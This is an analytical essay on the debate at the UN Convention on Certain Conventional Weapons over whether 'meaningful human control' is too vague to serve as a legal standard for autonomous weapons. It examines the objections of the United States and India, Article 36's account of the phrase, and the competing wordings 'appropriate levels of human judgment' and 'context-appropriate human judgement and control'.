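# Objections that meaningful human control is too vague to serve as a legal standard for autonomous weapons

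## What meaningful human control means and where it is debated

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Many states and campaign groups want international law to require "meaningful human control" over such weapons, meaning that people should have substantive, not just nominal, control over the use of force. The phrase dates from 2013, and states have argued over it since, mainly at the United Nations in Geneva. The United States and India have objected that it is too vague to serve as a legal standard.

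Some weapons already in service fit the definition. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles. The crew may have only seconds to react, so in its automatic mode the gun detects the missile, tracks it and fires without anyone giving the order. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It looks for the signals of enemy radars and can search a wide area for hours. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave the Harpy as an example of a deployed weapon that moves about and strikes targets no person has individually approved. UNIDIR also suggested a closer look at Phalanx because hardly anyone had worried about it.

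Nobody approves individual shots in either case, but a captain who switches on a ship's gun can know more about what it will hit than an officer who launches a Harpy. The captain knows where the gun is and that very little besides a missile flies at a warship at that speed. The officer does not know where a radar will turn up or who will be standing next to it.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to both weapons, and the debate centres on four of its duties. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack, according to *Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), requires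 attackers to do everything feasible to strike only lawful targets, to choose the means that minimise expected civilian harm, and to call an attack off if circumstances change. Legal review takes place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

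### The origin of the phrase

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal review, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013 to challenge British policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step, and as legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

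Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the minister's pledge of "human control" ruled out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The organisation therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and proposed three initial requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

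The British doctrine note had treated distinction and proportionality as hard problems that better software might one day solve. Article 36 replied that nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive relative to military advantage. In its view, finding that point takes a moral judgement, and IHL develops through people making such judgements and arguing over them, so even a machine that always got the answer right would change the nature of the law.

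Meaningful human control need not mean that a person approves every target. The main example in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, is a sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander picks an area and fires the shell over it. The shell's sensors then search for a target signature, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. The commander does not choose which object it hits, but has control through the choice of target parameters, the size and position of the area, and the short time for which the shell acts alone. Those limits matter because a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else might be hit and can apply the law.

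### The 2016 list of elements

By April 2016 Article 36 had a fuller account, which its managing partner Richard Moyes took to a UN meeting of experts. It started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold that both cases fail to reach. The person pressing the button falls short despite being formally in charge of every shot, while the sensor-fused shell may pass even though nobody approves the individual target.

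Four elements make up the control that the paper had in mind:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds in expected ways, is not prone to failure, fails without causing outcomes that its users should avoid, and works in a way that those users can understand.
- Accurate information. The user knows what the attack should achieve, how the weapon behaves and what surroundings it will work in. That includes knowing which objects the weapon will take for targets, whether or not the commander intends them, and whether civilians are present.
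- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention. A person decides to activate the weapon while the information is still good and, if the weapon runs for long, can stop it.
- Accountability to a certain standard. It reaches the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

The second element comes close to providing a way to measure control. Article 36 reasoned that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation always mean less predictability and so less control. The environments must be equally complex because a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. By this reasoning, users have much more control over Phalanx than over the Harpy, though both weapons meet the same definition of autonomy.

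Each element also raises the question of how much is enough, and the paper did not set a threshold for any of them. The term's originators acknowledged this, describing "meaningful" as mainly an indicator that the necessary form of control still needed to be defined. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called the whole phrase a placeholder.

The words "over individual attacks" added a more definite requirement. IHL attaches its duties to "an attack", a somewhat flexible term that may cover several strikes on several objects. The organisation feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the term much further, until a commander could make one legal assessment for a whole operation and leave the weapon to move from target to target within it. Requiring commanders to control each attack keeps the scope of an attack small and the legal assessment specific.

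Many people who took up the phrase dropped those words. UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that some speakers meant control over weapon systems, while others meant control over their "critical functions" (roughly, finding, selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. They also differed on what control is. For some, it meant an operator who monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. Others thought good design could provide control, as long as the weapon then worked reliably and predictably. Readings still differ. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take the phrase to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human, which is much stricter than what the organisation that coined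 it had asked for.

### The Convention, the Group and the consensus rule

States argue over the wording mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The Convention itself contains general provisions, and the protocols annexed to it prohibit or restrict particular weapons. There are five protocols so far, and according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the parties can negotiate and adopt new ones. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly had a sixth protocol in mind.

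The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since 2017. The Group is open to all parties, other states and non-governmental organisations. Its texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts known as the rolling text.

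Both the Group and the conferences of the parties decide by consensus. The Convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks closely and favours a ban, calls this a veto in its *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. In 2021 the Group could not even agree on how to reflect its own deliberations.

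The CCW's consensus rule makes individual words unusually important. In most parliaments, a majority can adopt a text over a minority's objections to its wording. In the CCW, if one determined delegation cannot accept a word, the text loses either that word or the whole sentence. For example, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a November 2026 report for an advocacy group's newsletter, describes how "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" in the mandate for further talks after Russia refused the stronger verb.

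The wording that emerges from this process tends to be wording that every state can accept. In 2019 the parties endorsed the principle that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons must be retained. The word "responsibility" establishes who answers for an attack but leaves open how closely anyone must control the weapon, which the word "control" would settle. The choice of term matters more when it is part of a prohibition. A version of the rolling text from November 2024 would have forbidden states to employ LAWS that operate without a specified kind of human control and judgement, so the adjective chosen to describe them would help determine which weapons were illegal.

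### Three wordings

Three formulas have competed for that place.

| Wording | Who uses it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaign groups, the ICRC and a number of states | People keep a substantive hold over the use of force, in the original version over each individual attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The United States, in its own policy | The design of a weapon allows commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force |
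| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The Group's chair, in the rolling text | People exercise both judgement and control, to a degree that varies with the situation |

Judgement differs from control because an officer can exercise excellent judgement in deciding to launch a weapon and then have no control over it. Article 36 did not deny that the law needs judgement, but it regarded control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of the machine, and so treated control as the primary issue. The American formula, from a 2012 Defense Department directive, mentions only judgement. The chair's formula includes both, and Bruun and colleagues report that most states liked it in 2025 because they saw judgement and control as two functions that lawful use equally requires.

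The adjectives differ less than they seem to. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" indicate that the required level of control varies with the circumstances. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general, and partly because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. But the organisation's own account also depends on context, as its comparison of sea and land shows. Unlike "context-appropriate", "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies in all circumstances. "Context-appropriate" is compatible with such a minimum, but a state that wanted to could read it as allowing very little human involvement in some settings.

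Agreeing on the chair's words would also not settle their legal standing. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that IHL already implicitly requires human judgement and control. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not as existing legal requirements. The older phrase is still in use. With the parties meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC put it in the headline of an appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that urged states to act without delay.

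The United States and India object that the phrase "meaningful human control" is imprecise, so that states can endorse it without agreeing on what it would require of them. They also object that it covers too little, because people shape a weapon's behaviour when they develop, acquire and deploy it, not only when they use it.

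## The United States' objection: the phrase is imprecise and looks at the wrong thing

The United States first objected that the phrase covers too little, and only later that it is vague. The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and most of the states that spoke stressed meaningful human control over decisions to target and attack. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, an account of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recorded that only India and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse the idea. On the last day, in Wareham's paraphrase, the US delegation objected that the phrase did not sufficiently capture the "full range of human activity in development and use".

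In the same speech, the delegation argued that machines do not make decisions but receive inputs and compare them with parameters that people have set. The Arms Control Association reported that the head of the delegation, Stephen Townley, had opened the week by complaining that the debate still evoked a humanoid machine picking its own targets in a city. If a weapon only applies criteria that people gave it, then the engineers who wrote the criteria, the testers who checked them and the officials who approved the weapon all helped determine what it hits, long before the attack. A phrase that directs attention to the officer who launches the weapon leaves these people out.

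The same reasoning can make the word "control" meaningless. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, cites a blog post by Charli Carpenter, a member of Article 36's delegation to the 2014 meeting. According to Carpenter, an American delegate implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, because people create and program them. On that view, no weapon could lack human control, so a rule requiring it would exclude as little as the British minister's 2013 pledge did.

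Michael Meier delivered the American opening statements over the next two years, and at first left the phrase out. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, delivered on 13 November, Meier (2014) proposed that states collect best practices for reviewing new weapons. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, delivered on 13 April, Meier (2015) described the Pentagon's approval process. Several other states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report on the 2015 meeting, which Crootof quotes.

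The United States made both complaints in a speech on 11 April 2016. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) said that many delegates had called "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand, and that the United States shared their concern. Meier added that the relationship between people and machine runs through the whole development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target", so the United States found it more useful to talk about "appropriate levels of human judgment". Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, reports that the U.S. delegation also argued that week that no single standard of human control would fit every case and that states needed flexible policy standards.

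### One phrase and several readings

Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires a person's informed approval of each action by the weapon. State Y thinks a person need only watch the weapon and be able to veto what it does. State Z thinks the original programming is enough. These readings would lead to very different laws. State X's reading would forbid navies to run Phalanx in its automatic mode. State Y's would allow it if a sailor had time to stop the gun, but would forbid launching a Harpy that could not be called off. State Z's would allow both.

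A term is vague if it has a clear core but no sharp boundary, like "tall", and ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, like "bank". "Meaningful human control" is vague about how many hours a Harpy may search before the officer who launched it has lost control. States X, Y and Z face ambiguity, because they have agreed to the same words but to three different requirements. The United States' complaint about divergent interpretations is mainly about ambiguity, which is the more serious defect in a treaty, because parties who meant roughly the same thing to begin with can work out borderline cases over time.

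In *Command Responsibility*, the US Army lawyer Miller (2021) expects states to interpret "meaningful human control" according to their attitudes to autonomous weapons. The United States and others might read it as calling for measures that carry out the commander's intent and preserve human judgement, while states that are warier of the weapons might read it as calling for direct control of everything a weapon could do. Miller grants that an ambiguous term can help diplomats reach consensus, but sees little value in one that soldiers must apply as a legal obligation. Miller still thinks the phrase is worth keeping and proposes a definition based on commanders' duties.

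The phrase's supporters also disagreed among themselves. Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group led by academics, both wanted the phrase in the same treaty. In 2014 the committee published minimum conditions for meaningful control, which Crootof reprints. Under these conditions, a commander must be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, and must have a means to suspend or abort it rapidly. Nobody can call back an artillery shell in flight, so Article 36's sensor-fused shell would seem to fail this test.

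More detailed definitions help less than one might hope. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined meaningful control partly as informed decisions by operators who have sufficient information and proper training. Crootof expects that states would then argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead of "meaningful". That seems right, but the definition would turn some of the ambiguity into vagueness, and it is easier to argue over how much training is sufficient than over whether anybody needs to watch the weapon at all.

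The United States returned to the problem on 22 September 2020, in a discussion of how to characterise the weapons themselves. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) says that some delegations might be using the same term to mean different things, and that others might be using different terms to mean the same thing. The second possibility is awkward for the American position, because the dispute over "control" and "judgment" may be an example of it.

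### The 2018 working paper

The United States gives its fullest account of the subject in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper for the Group dated 28 August 2018. The paper treats the key issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon does this, a commander who intends to comply with the law can do so.

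The opposite is an "unintended engagement", in which force harms people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Accidental strikes on civilians or friendly forces are the obvious cases. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on an authorised target can count too, if the facts change between the authorisation and the attack, as in the paper's example of a ceasefire. A weapon must therefore complete its attack within the time its users intended, and otherwise stop or request further instructions.

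Intent is a useful test because it counts malfunction, sabotage and out-of-date information as failures, whether or not a person was holding the controls. But the result depends on how specific the intention was. If an officer launches a Harpy to destroy a particular radar, hitting a different one is a failure. If the order is to destroy any enemy radar in a large area, almost any hit on a radar fulfills the intention, though the officer may know little about who is standing beside it. The limit on collateral damage covers some of these cases, but it does not settle how much the officer must find out before launching.

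The United States called "appropriate", in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every context. The right level can differ by weapon, by kind of warfare, by whether the weapon is used on land, at sea or in the air, and even by function within a single weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. Phalanx, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence system can hit incoming missiles and other projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. The United States expected such cases to become more common as engineers improve the autonomous functions.

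The paper then distinguishes judgement from control. An operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercise little, if any, judgement, pressing the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. An operator may also judge better while doing less by hand, because automating basic tasks leaves more time to understand the wider situation.

Another example is a safety system on US Air Force aircraft. When the computer detects that a plane is about to fly into the ground, it takes over, steers clear and returns control to the pilot. For those few seconds, the plane does what the pilot wants even though the pilot isn't controlling it. The example is an imperfect model for weapons, because practically every pilot wants to avoid the ground on every flight, while a commander's wishes about targets are never that constant.

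The United States openly acknowledged that its policy reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions", a word the paper puts in quotation marks. The weapon need not determine whether a target is lawful, because people can limit what it attacks. They can confine it to an enemy headquarters complex, where its use resembles artillery fire on an area that is itself a military objective. They can also set it to react only to a signal that civilian objects do not normally emit, such as that of an enemy radar.

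The paper adopts a scheme from the Group's chair, who had identified four points at which people and machines interact: research and development; testing and review; deployment and command; and use, including the power to abort. The United States wanted states to consider these points together, because a problem that appears at one may be solved at another. For example, operators may not trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Orders given on the battlefield will not fix that, but a research programme might, and the paper cites a Pentagon project to build AI systems that can explain their rationale.

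### "The Misplaced Focus of 'Human Control'"

The last part of the United States' working paper criticises the alternative to the American approach. In April 2018, delegations had discussed human control, supervision, oversight and judgement, and some had called for new standards to guarantee a minimum of control. The United States replied that the concept of human control invites divergent interpretations, which hinder discussion, and that an emphasis on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". The American delegation still used nearly the same words in a statement on 26 March 2019, which Miller quotes.

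The practical argument is that the means of controlling a weapon are often specific to it, so what states learn by discussing one system may be of little use for another. The legal argument is that earlier weapons treaties set no general standard for control systems. On this view, the purpose is to ensure distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is a useful means to those ends that should not become an end in itself.

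The United States also argues that sensors and computers let people decide when, where and how to use force without constantly steering the weapon, and that "smart" weapons have given states more control over force. The examples include the Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on a target that a person has identified, as well as the HARM anti-radiation missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense categories of targets themselves. In the American view, a lack of manual control does not create a gap in accountability, because machines are not "intervening moral agents" and the people who decide to use a weapon remain responsible for that decision.

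Most of this is persuasive against a demand for manual control, but much less so against the phrase as its originators meant it. Article 36 had presented sensor-fused shells like SMArt 155 five years earlier as weapons that a commander can control. The operator who approves strikes by reflex closely resembles the person pressing the "fire" button in Article 36's paper of April 2016. Both sides think this person's role is inadequate, but the United States describes it as control without judgement and Article 36 as no real control. The American example only works if "control" means manual control. Yet the United States itself used the word in a broader sense when it wrote that smart weapons increase control over the use of force, although it had found that sense unhelpful when others used it.

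Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 paper with Richard Moyes, has long argued that the two camps are closer than they think. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff maintains that meaningful human control consists of processes and rules that people set up before, during and after a war, rather than physical control, which nobody has over an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. American doctrine already has something similar in "positive control", the assurance that forces carry out authorised instructions, and "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use. Together they come close to the commander's intent in the working paper. Roff thinks the American formula and the campaigners' phrase are "essentially saying the same thing".

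If so, the charge that the phrase looks at the wrong thing is largely a misreading. The charge of ambiguity still holds, and the misreading is some evidence for it, because five years after the phrase appeared, a government with a large legal staff was treating "control" as mainly a matter of manual operation. Roff concedes that the requirements for meaningful control have become "a set of sliding goal posts" and that some participants reject the idea of control that is not physical, so the United States was answering a view that some people in the debate hold.

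### The arguments of 2025 and the counter-proposal of 2026

In 2025 the United States also opposed the chair's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", even though it included "judgement", the word the United States preferred. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records the reasons the United States gave at an online meeting on 28 May. It said that the term was new and that neither treaty nor customary IHL required it. It also said that states already interpreted "human control" and similar terms differently, and that combining the words "in a single package" and treating them as one standard would give states still more room to do so.

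The argument about existing law does not show that the term is imprecise, because a rule's clarity does not depend on whether it is new. The argument still matters to a government that does not want new duties, and Australia and the United Kingdom, which supported the term, agreed that human control is not a separate requirement of IHL. Austria answered that developing the law is the job of states.

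The argument against requiring both judgement and control is stronger than it first looks. If states disagree about what each term means, a standard that combines them adds a third disagreement, over where one ends and the other begins. At the same meeting, South Africa associated control with the direct operation of the weapon and judgement with the higher-level decision to authorise its use. Australia counted design, development and testing among the measures of control. Germany thought that control already includes an element of judgement. All three could support a text that requires both. But if a weapon's makers tested it thoroughly and its operators cannot influence it after launch, it might satisfy Australia's idea of control but not South Africa's.

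Instead of the package, the United States wanted the Group to spell out existing duties under IHL and specific measures for carrying them out. It accepted control as one of these measures. Without these specifics, it warned, states would end up with a subjective approach that each would implement differently depending on its policies.

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful or context-appropriate control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani on the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. At the Group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The argument for this wording was that it better reflects the flexible standard in Pentagon policy and still satisfies IHL.

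Under the proposal, the test applies to the person rather than the weapon. Good faith ordinarily means honesty, so an officer who sincerely but wrongly believes that a weapon will ignore ambulances has acted in good faith. The word "care" presumably addresses part of this problem, since a careful officer would have checked. But the phrase does not specify how much checking is enough, or whether the officer must be able to limit or stop the weapon once it is running. States seem unlikely to interpret it more uniformly than the words it was meant to replace.

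### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American formula comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Meier told the 2015 meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of autonomous weapons, and that it adds requirements to those that every American weapon must meet.

The 2012 version applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the working paper describes its requirements in some detail:

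- Testing. Developers must assess how a weapon performs under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it, and must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more the assessment has to establish.
- Safeguards. The weapon needs safeties and protection against tampering, so that failures and unauthorised users are less likely to cause an unintended engagement.
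- Training. Officials must certify that operators know what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. Studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft had shown that operator error was often to blame.
- Interface. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the status of the system, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
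- Use. Commanders must employ the weapon in ways that fit its design, testing and approval.

Senior officials must also approve weapons that use autonomy in new ways, once before formal development and again before fielding. The officials draw on military, acquisition, legal and policy expertise. Every weapon the department intends to buy gets a separate legal review.

According to Mako and Al-Thani, the 2023 version keeps the requirements for appropriate levels of human judgment, rigorous verification, realistic testing and legal review. A weapon can therefore fail under the directive for many specific reasons, such as an incomprehensible display or untrained operators. But neither version specifies a minimum acceptable level of human judgment.

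### Whether "appropriate" is any clearer than "meaningful"

In April 2016 Acheson pointed out in reply that the United States had not made clear how much human judgement an individual attack would need to be permissible. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), an academic article, likewise notes that the directive contains procedures for ensuring the appropriate level of judgement but never specifies that level.

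The criticism is correct, and even readers who favour the American formula interpret it differently. Mako and Al-Thani take it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. But the working paper describes with approval an artillery shell that finds its own target, and nobody can override a shell after it is fired. Perhaps "when necessary" reconciles the two, but then the whole standard depends on what those words mean.

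"Appropriate" is also more open-ended than "meaningful" because it does not imply a minimum that applies everywhere, and the United States expects better technology to make less human involvement appropriate in more situations. A state could therefore reduce the human role year after year and still comply with the formula.

The United States does have an answer, though it has to be pieced together from its statements. "Appropriate" is a term in a domestic policy. Testing, training and two rounds of senior review establish what it means for each weapon, and if officials disagree, someone in the Pentagon hierarchy can decide. A treaty among 128 states would have no such hierarchy, so each party would interpret "meaningful" for itself and accuse the others of getting it wrong. Similarly, according to the chair's report on the 2015 meeting, which Crootof also quotes, meaningful human control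 might be useful as a policy approach but could introduce ambiguity into the existing law on targeting if used as a legal criterion.

This answer explains how a government can use an open term at home and reasonably object to one in a treaty, so the charge of simple hypocrisy fails. It also shows that "appropriate" works, to the extent that it does, because of the definite requirements around it. But the drafters of a treaty could surround "meaningful" with definite requirements too. Article 36 made this point in the May 2025 consultation, where it described the contested terms as shorthand that more specific rules must fill out. The American answer is therefore a much weaker objection to a treaty that sets out such rules than to one that contains little beyond the phrase itself.

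The United States has also promoted its wording internationally. In 2016 Meier recommended "appropriate levels of human judgment" to other states as the more useful phrase, and the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" for an international text. The Group's mandate left open whether that text would be binding, so the United States can say that it was not proposing a treaty obligation. But other states would still have had to interpret the words without a Pentagon review to guide them. A domestic policy also gives other countries little assurance, because the government that wrote it can change it and its own officials decide whether a weapon complies. Mako and Al-Thani, who are broadly sympathetic to the American position, warn that without stronger safeguards the flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive".

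A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic showed how much can depend on whether a limit is set by policy or by contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Mako and Al-Thani write that the Pentagon resisted such restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use", while its resulting agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. A supplier that relies on existing policy gets only the limits in that policy, and Directive 3000.09 lets the department decide the level of human judgement.

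Imprecision does not fully explain the American objection, because the United States also opposes fixed thresholds, which it considers arbitrary and too rigid for the variety of weapons and missions. A rule that no weapon may search for targets for more than 30 minutes would be precise, but the United States would presumably like it less than "meaningful human control". Its position is consistent if it wants a detailed account of existing duties, with measures that each state adapts to its own weapons. In 2018, however, it also thought it impractical to codify best practices, because new technology might soon make them obsolete. Clearer wording would address the complaint about divergent interpretations, but not the objection to a common minimum.

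## India's objection: an undefined phrase creates uncertain obligations

India objects that if a treaty required human control without an agreed definition, a state that signed it could not tell whether it had to change how it designs its weapons, how it deploys them, or only how its officers use them. India made this argument most fully in September 2025, but parts of it are ten years older.

### Early doubts, 2014 to 2016

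At first, India was more concerned about who would have autonomous weapons and how readily they would use them than about wording. In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma*, delivered that November, Varma (2014), India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, asked for controls on armed conflict that would not widen the technology gap between states. Varma also worried that governments would turn to force more easily if they expected fewer casualties on their own side. The speech does not mention meaningful human control, and Varma (2015) repeated the same points a year later in another *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma*.

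In April 2015, in *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Varma (2015) spoke of "wide divergences" over meaningful human control. Varma doubted whether anyone could distinguish between "oversight, review, control or judgement", or say how they would apply to a weapon from its conception and design through to its use. Varma said states should keep talking and not jump to conclusions.

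The United States cited the many stages of a weapon's life in support of its own wording, while India treated them as an open question. The question was fair, because a designer does not control a weapon in the same way as the officer who launches it. Varma's list of hard-to-distinguish words also included "judgement", so India's doubts in 2015 extended to the American wording.

At the next expert meeting, in April 2016, ten states defined autonomous weapons, but India declined to. Wareham recorded that India called the definitions "self-serving" because they sought to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. This criticism had some merit. Britain, for example, defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could understand what a commander intends, and said that the discussion should not cover existing highly automated weapons.

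India's own description of autonomous weapons, given in March 2019, could be criticized on the same grounds. Trisha Ray's 2020 article *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* reports that India listed five characteristics, including complex self-learning and the ability to make decisions that nobody had programmed in advance. Ray notes that this put India's position close to Britain's. India's description would also exclude Phalanx and the Harpy, which only match what they sense against criteria that people have set.

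### Whether the phrase could legitimise the weapons

Human Rights Watch reported another Indian concern in a 2020 survey of countries' positions, that using the concept of meaningful human control could legitimise autonomous weapons. The Quint, an Indian news site, similarly reported that India feared the issue of human control would legitimise their spread. The reasoning is presumably that a treaty requiring such control would also define which autonomous weapons states may have, and a government could then declare that its own weapons met the requirement.

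The worry seems to have existed by April 2015. Two days before Varma spoke, Article 36 told states in its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) that it did not see the phrase as "a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons". It thought showing meaningful human control over such weapons would be very difficult.

India probably made this argument, though the evidence is second-hand and Varma's speeches of 2014 and 2015 do not contain it. The argument fits the remark about whitewashing, which came on a day when Poland and Japan had both described the weapons in terms of meaningful human control. By 2023 India had the opposite worry, that states would condemn useful technology wholesale.

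### Definitions before duties

Varma's successors asked states to agree on concepts first. Ray (2023), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, emphasised "uniformity" in how states understand and interpret the concepts in practice, particularly when they develop and deploy the weapons. Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, delivered on 26 August, said that consensus on characterisation and definitions must be the Group's priority.

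In the March 2024 *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control and disarmament, but that "much more work" was needed before meaningful negotiations on one for autonomous weapons. In the meantime, India could support a politically binding instrument based on the eleven guiding principles that the Group produced in 2019.

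Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert, told the 2016 meeting that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations, and that existing treaties do not define every category of weapon exhaustively. If definitions must come first in a body that works by consensus, any state that disputes one can delay everything after it.

### What India wanted to change in March 2025

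Permanent Mission of India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) records India's view that "control" and "judgement" are both subjective and that it is unclear how to quantify them. India nevertheless asked the chair to delete "human control" throughout the draft text and keep "human judgement". It argued that the Group had no consensus on human control, that control can also be exercised through software, and that judgement is broad enough to include control, since people control things only by applying their judgement.

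Deleting "control" would not have made the text much more precise. If judgement is as subjective as control and also broader, a text that mentions only judgement is at least as open to interpretation as before. The deletion would have removed one contested word and the question of how control relates to judgement, but the text might then have required nothing of an officer after the launch.

India also wanted to loosen the parts of the draft that would have made the term more definite. Under one paragraph, states were to limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. India regarded these limits as options among many and proposed prefacing them with "where appropriate and feasible". In the section on reducing risks, it preferred "states are encouraged to" to "should". It also considered "traceability" and "explainability" inherently subjective,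 but was willing to keep them on the understanding that they were not obligations.

India evidently accepts an undefined term as long as it does not bind anyone. That position is coherent, and it explains why the same delegation can be relaxed about "explainability" but strict about "control". It does not explain India's treatment of the limits on duration and area, which are the most measurable things in the draft. A limit set in hours is clear, so the concern there must be how much the text would require.

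### The statement of 2 September 2025

The Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India on Chair's Text* (2025) objects to the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India first noted that the Group had agreed in its 2019 report that human judgement was essential, and in its 2023 report to the term "control", "without linking one with the other". The idea of context came from guiding principle (c) of 2019, which says that states deciding on the quality and extent of human-machine interaction should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

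The chair had "clubbed" these terms together. India granted that this was helpful when states disagreed so widely, but said it might leave the terms open to misrepresentation.

The chair's formula joins terms that everybody has already accepted, but it uses them differently. In guiding principle (c), context is something to consider when working out how people and machines should interact. In the chair's formula, context determines how much judgement and control a state must provide, and a weapon could fail that test. A government could have accepted all three terms without accepting the test.

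In March, India said that the Group had no consensus on "human control", but in September it said that the Group had agreed to "control" two years earlier. Both claims can be true only if control need not be human, as the remark about software suggests. In that case, the chair's wording is ambiguous in a way that India did not spell out, because "human" may describe both nouns or only the first. By 31 August 2026, the British delegation was describing the draft's wording as "control and human judgment", which leaves "control" without the adjective, according to the session transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

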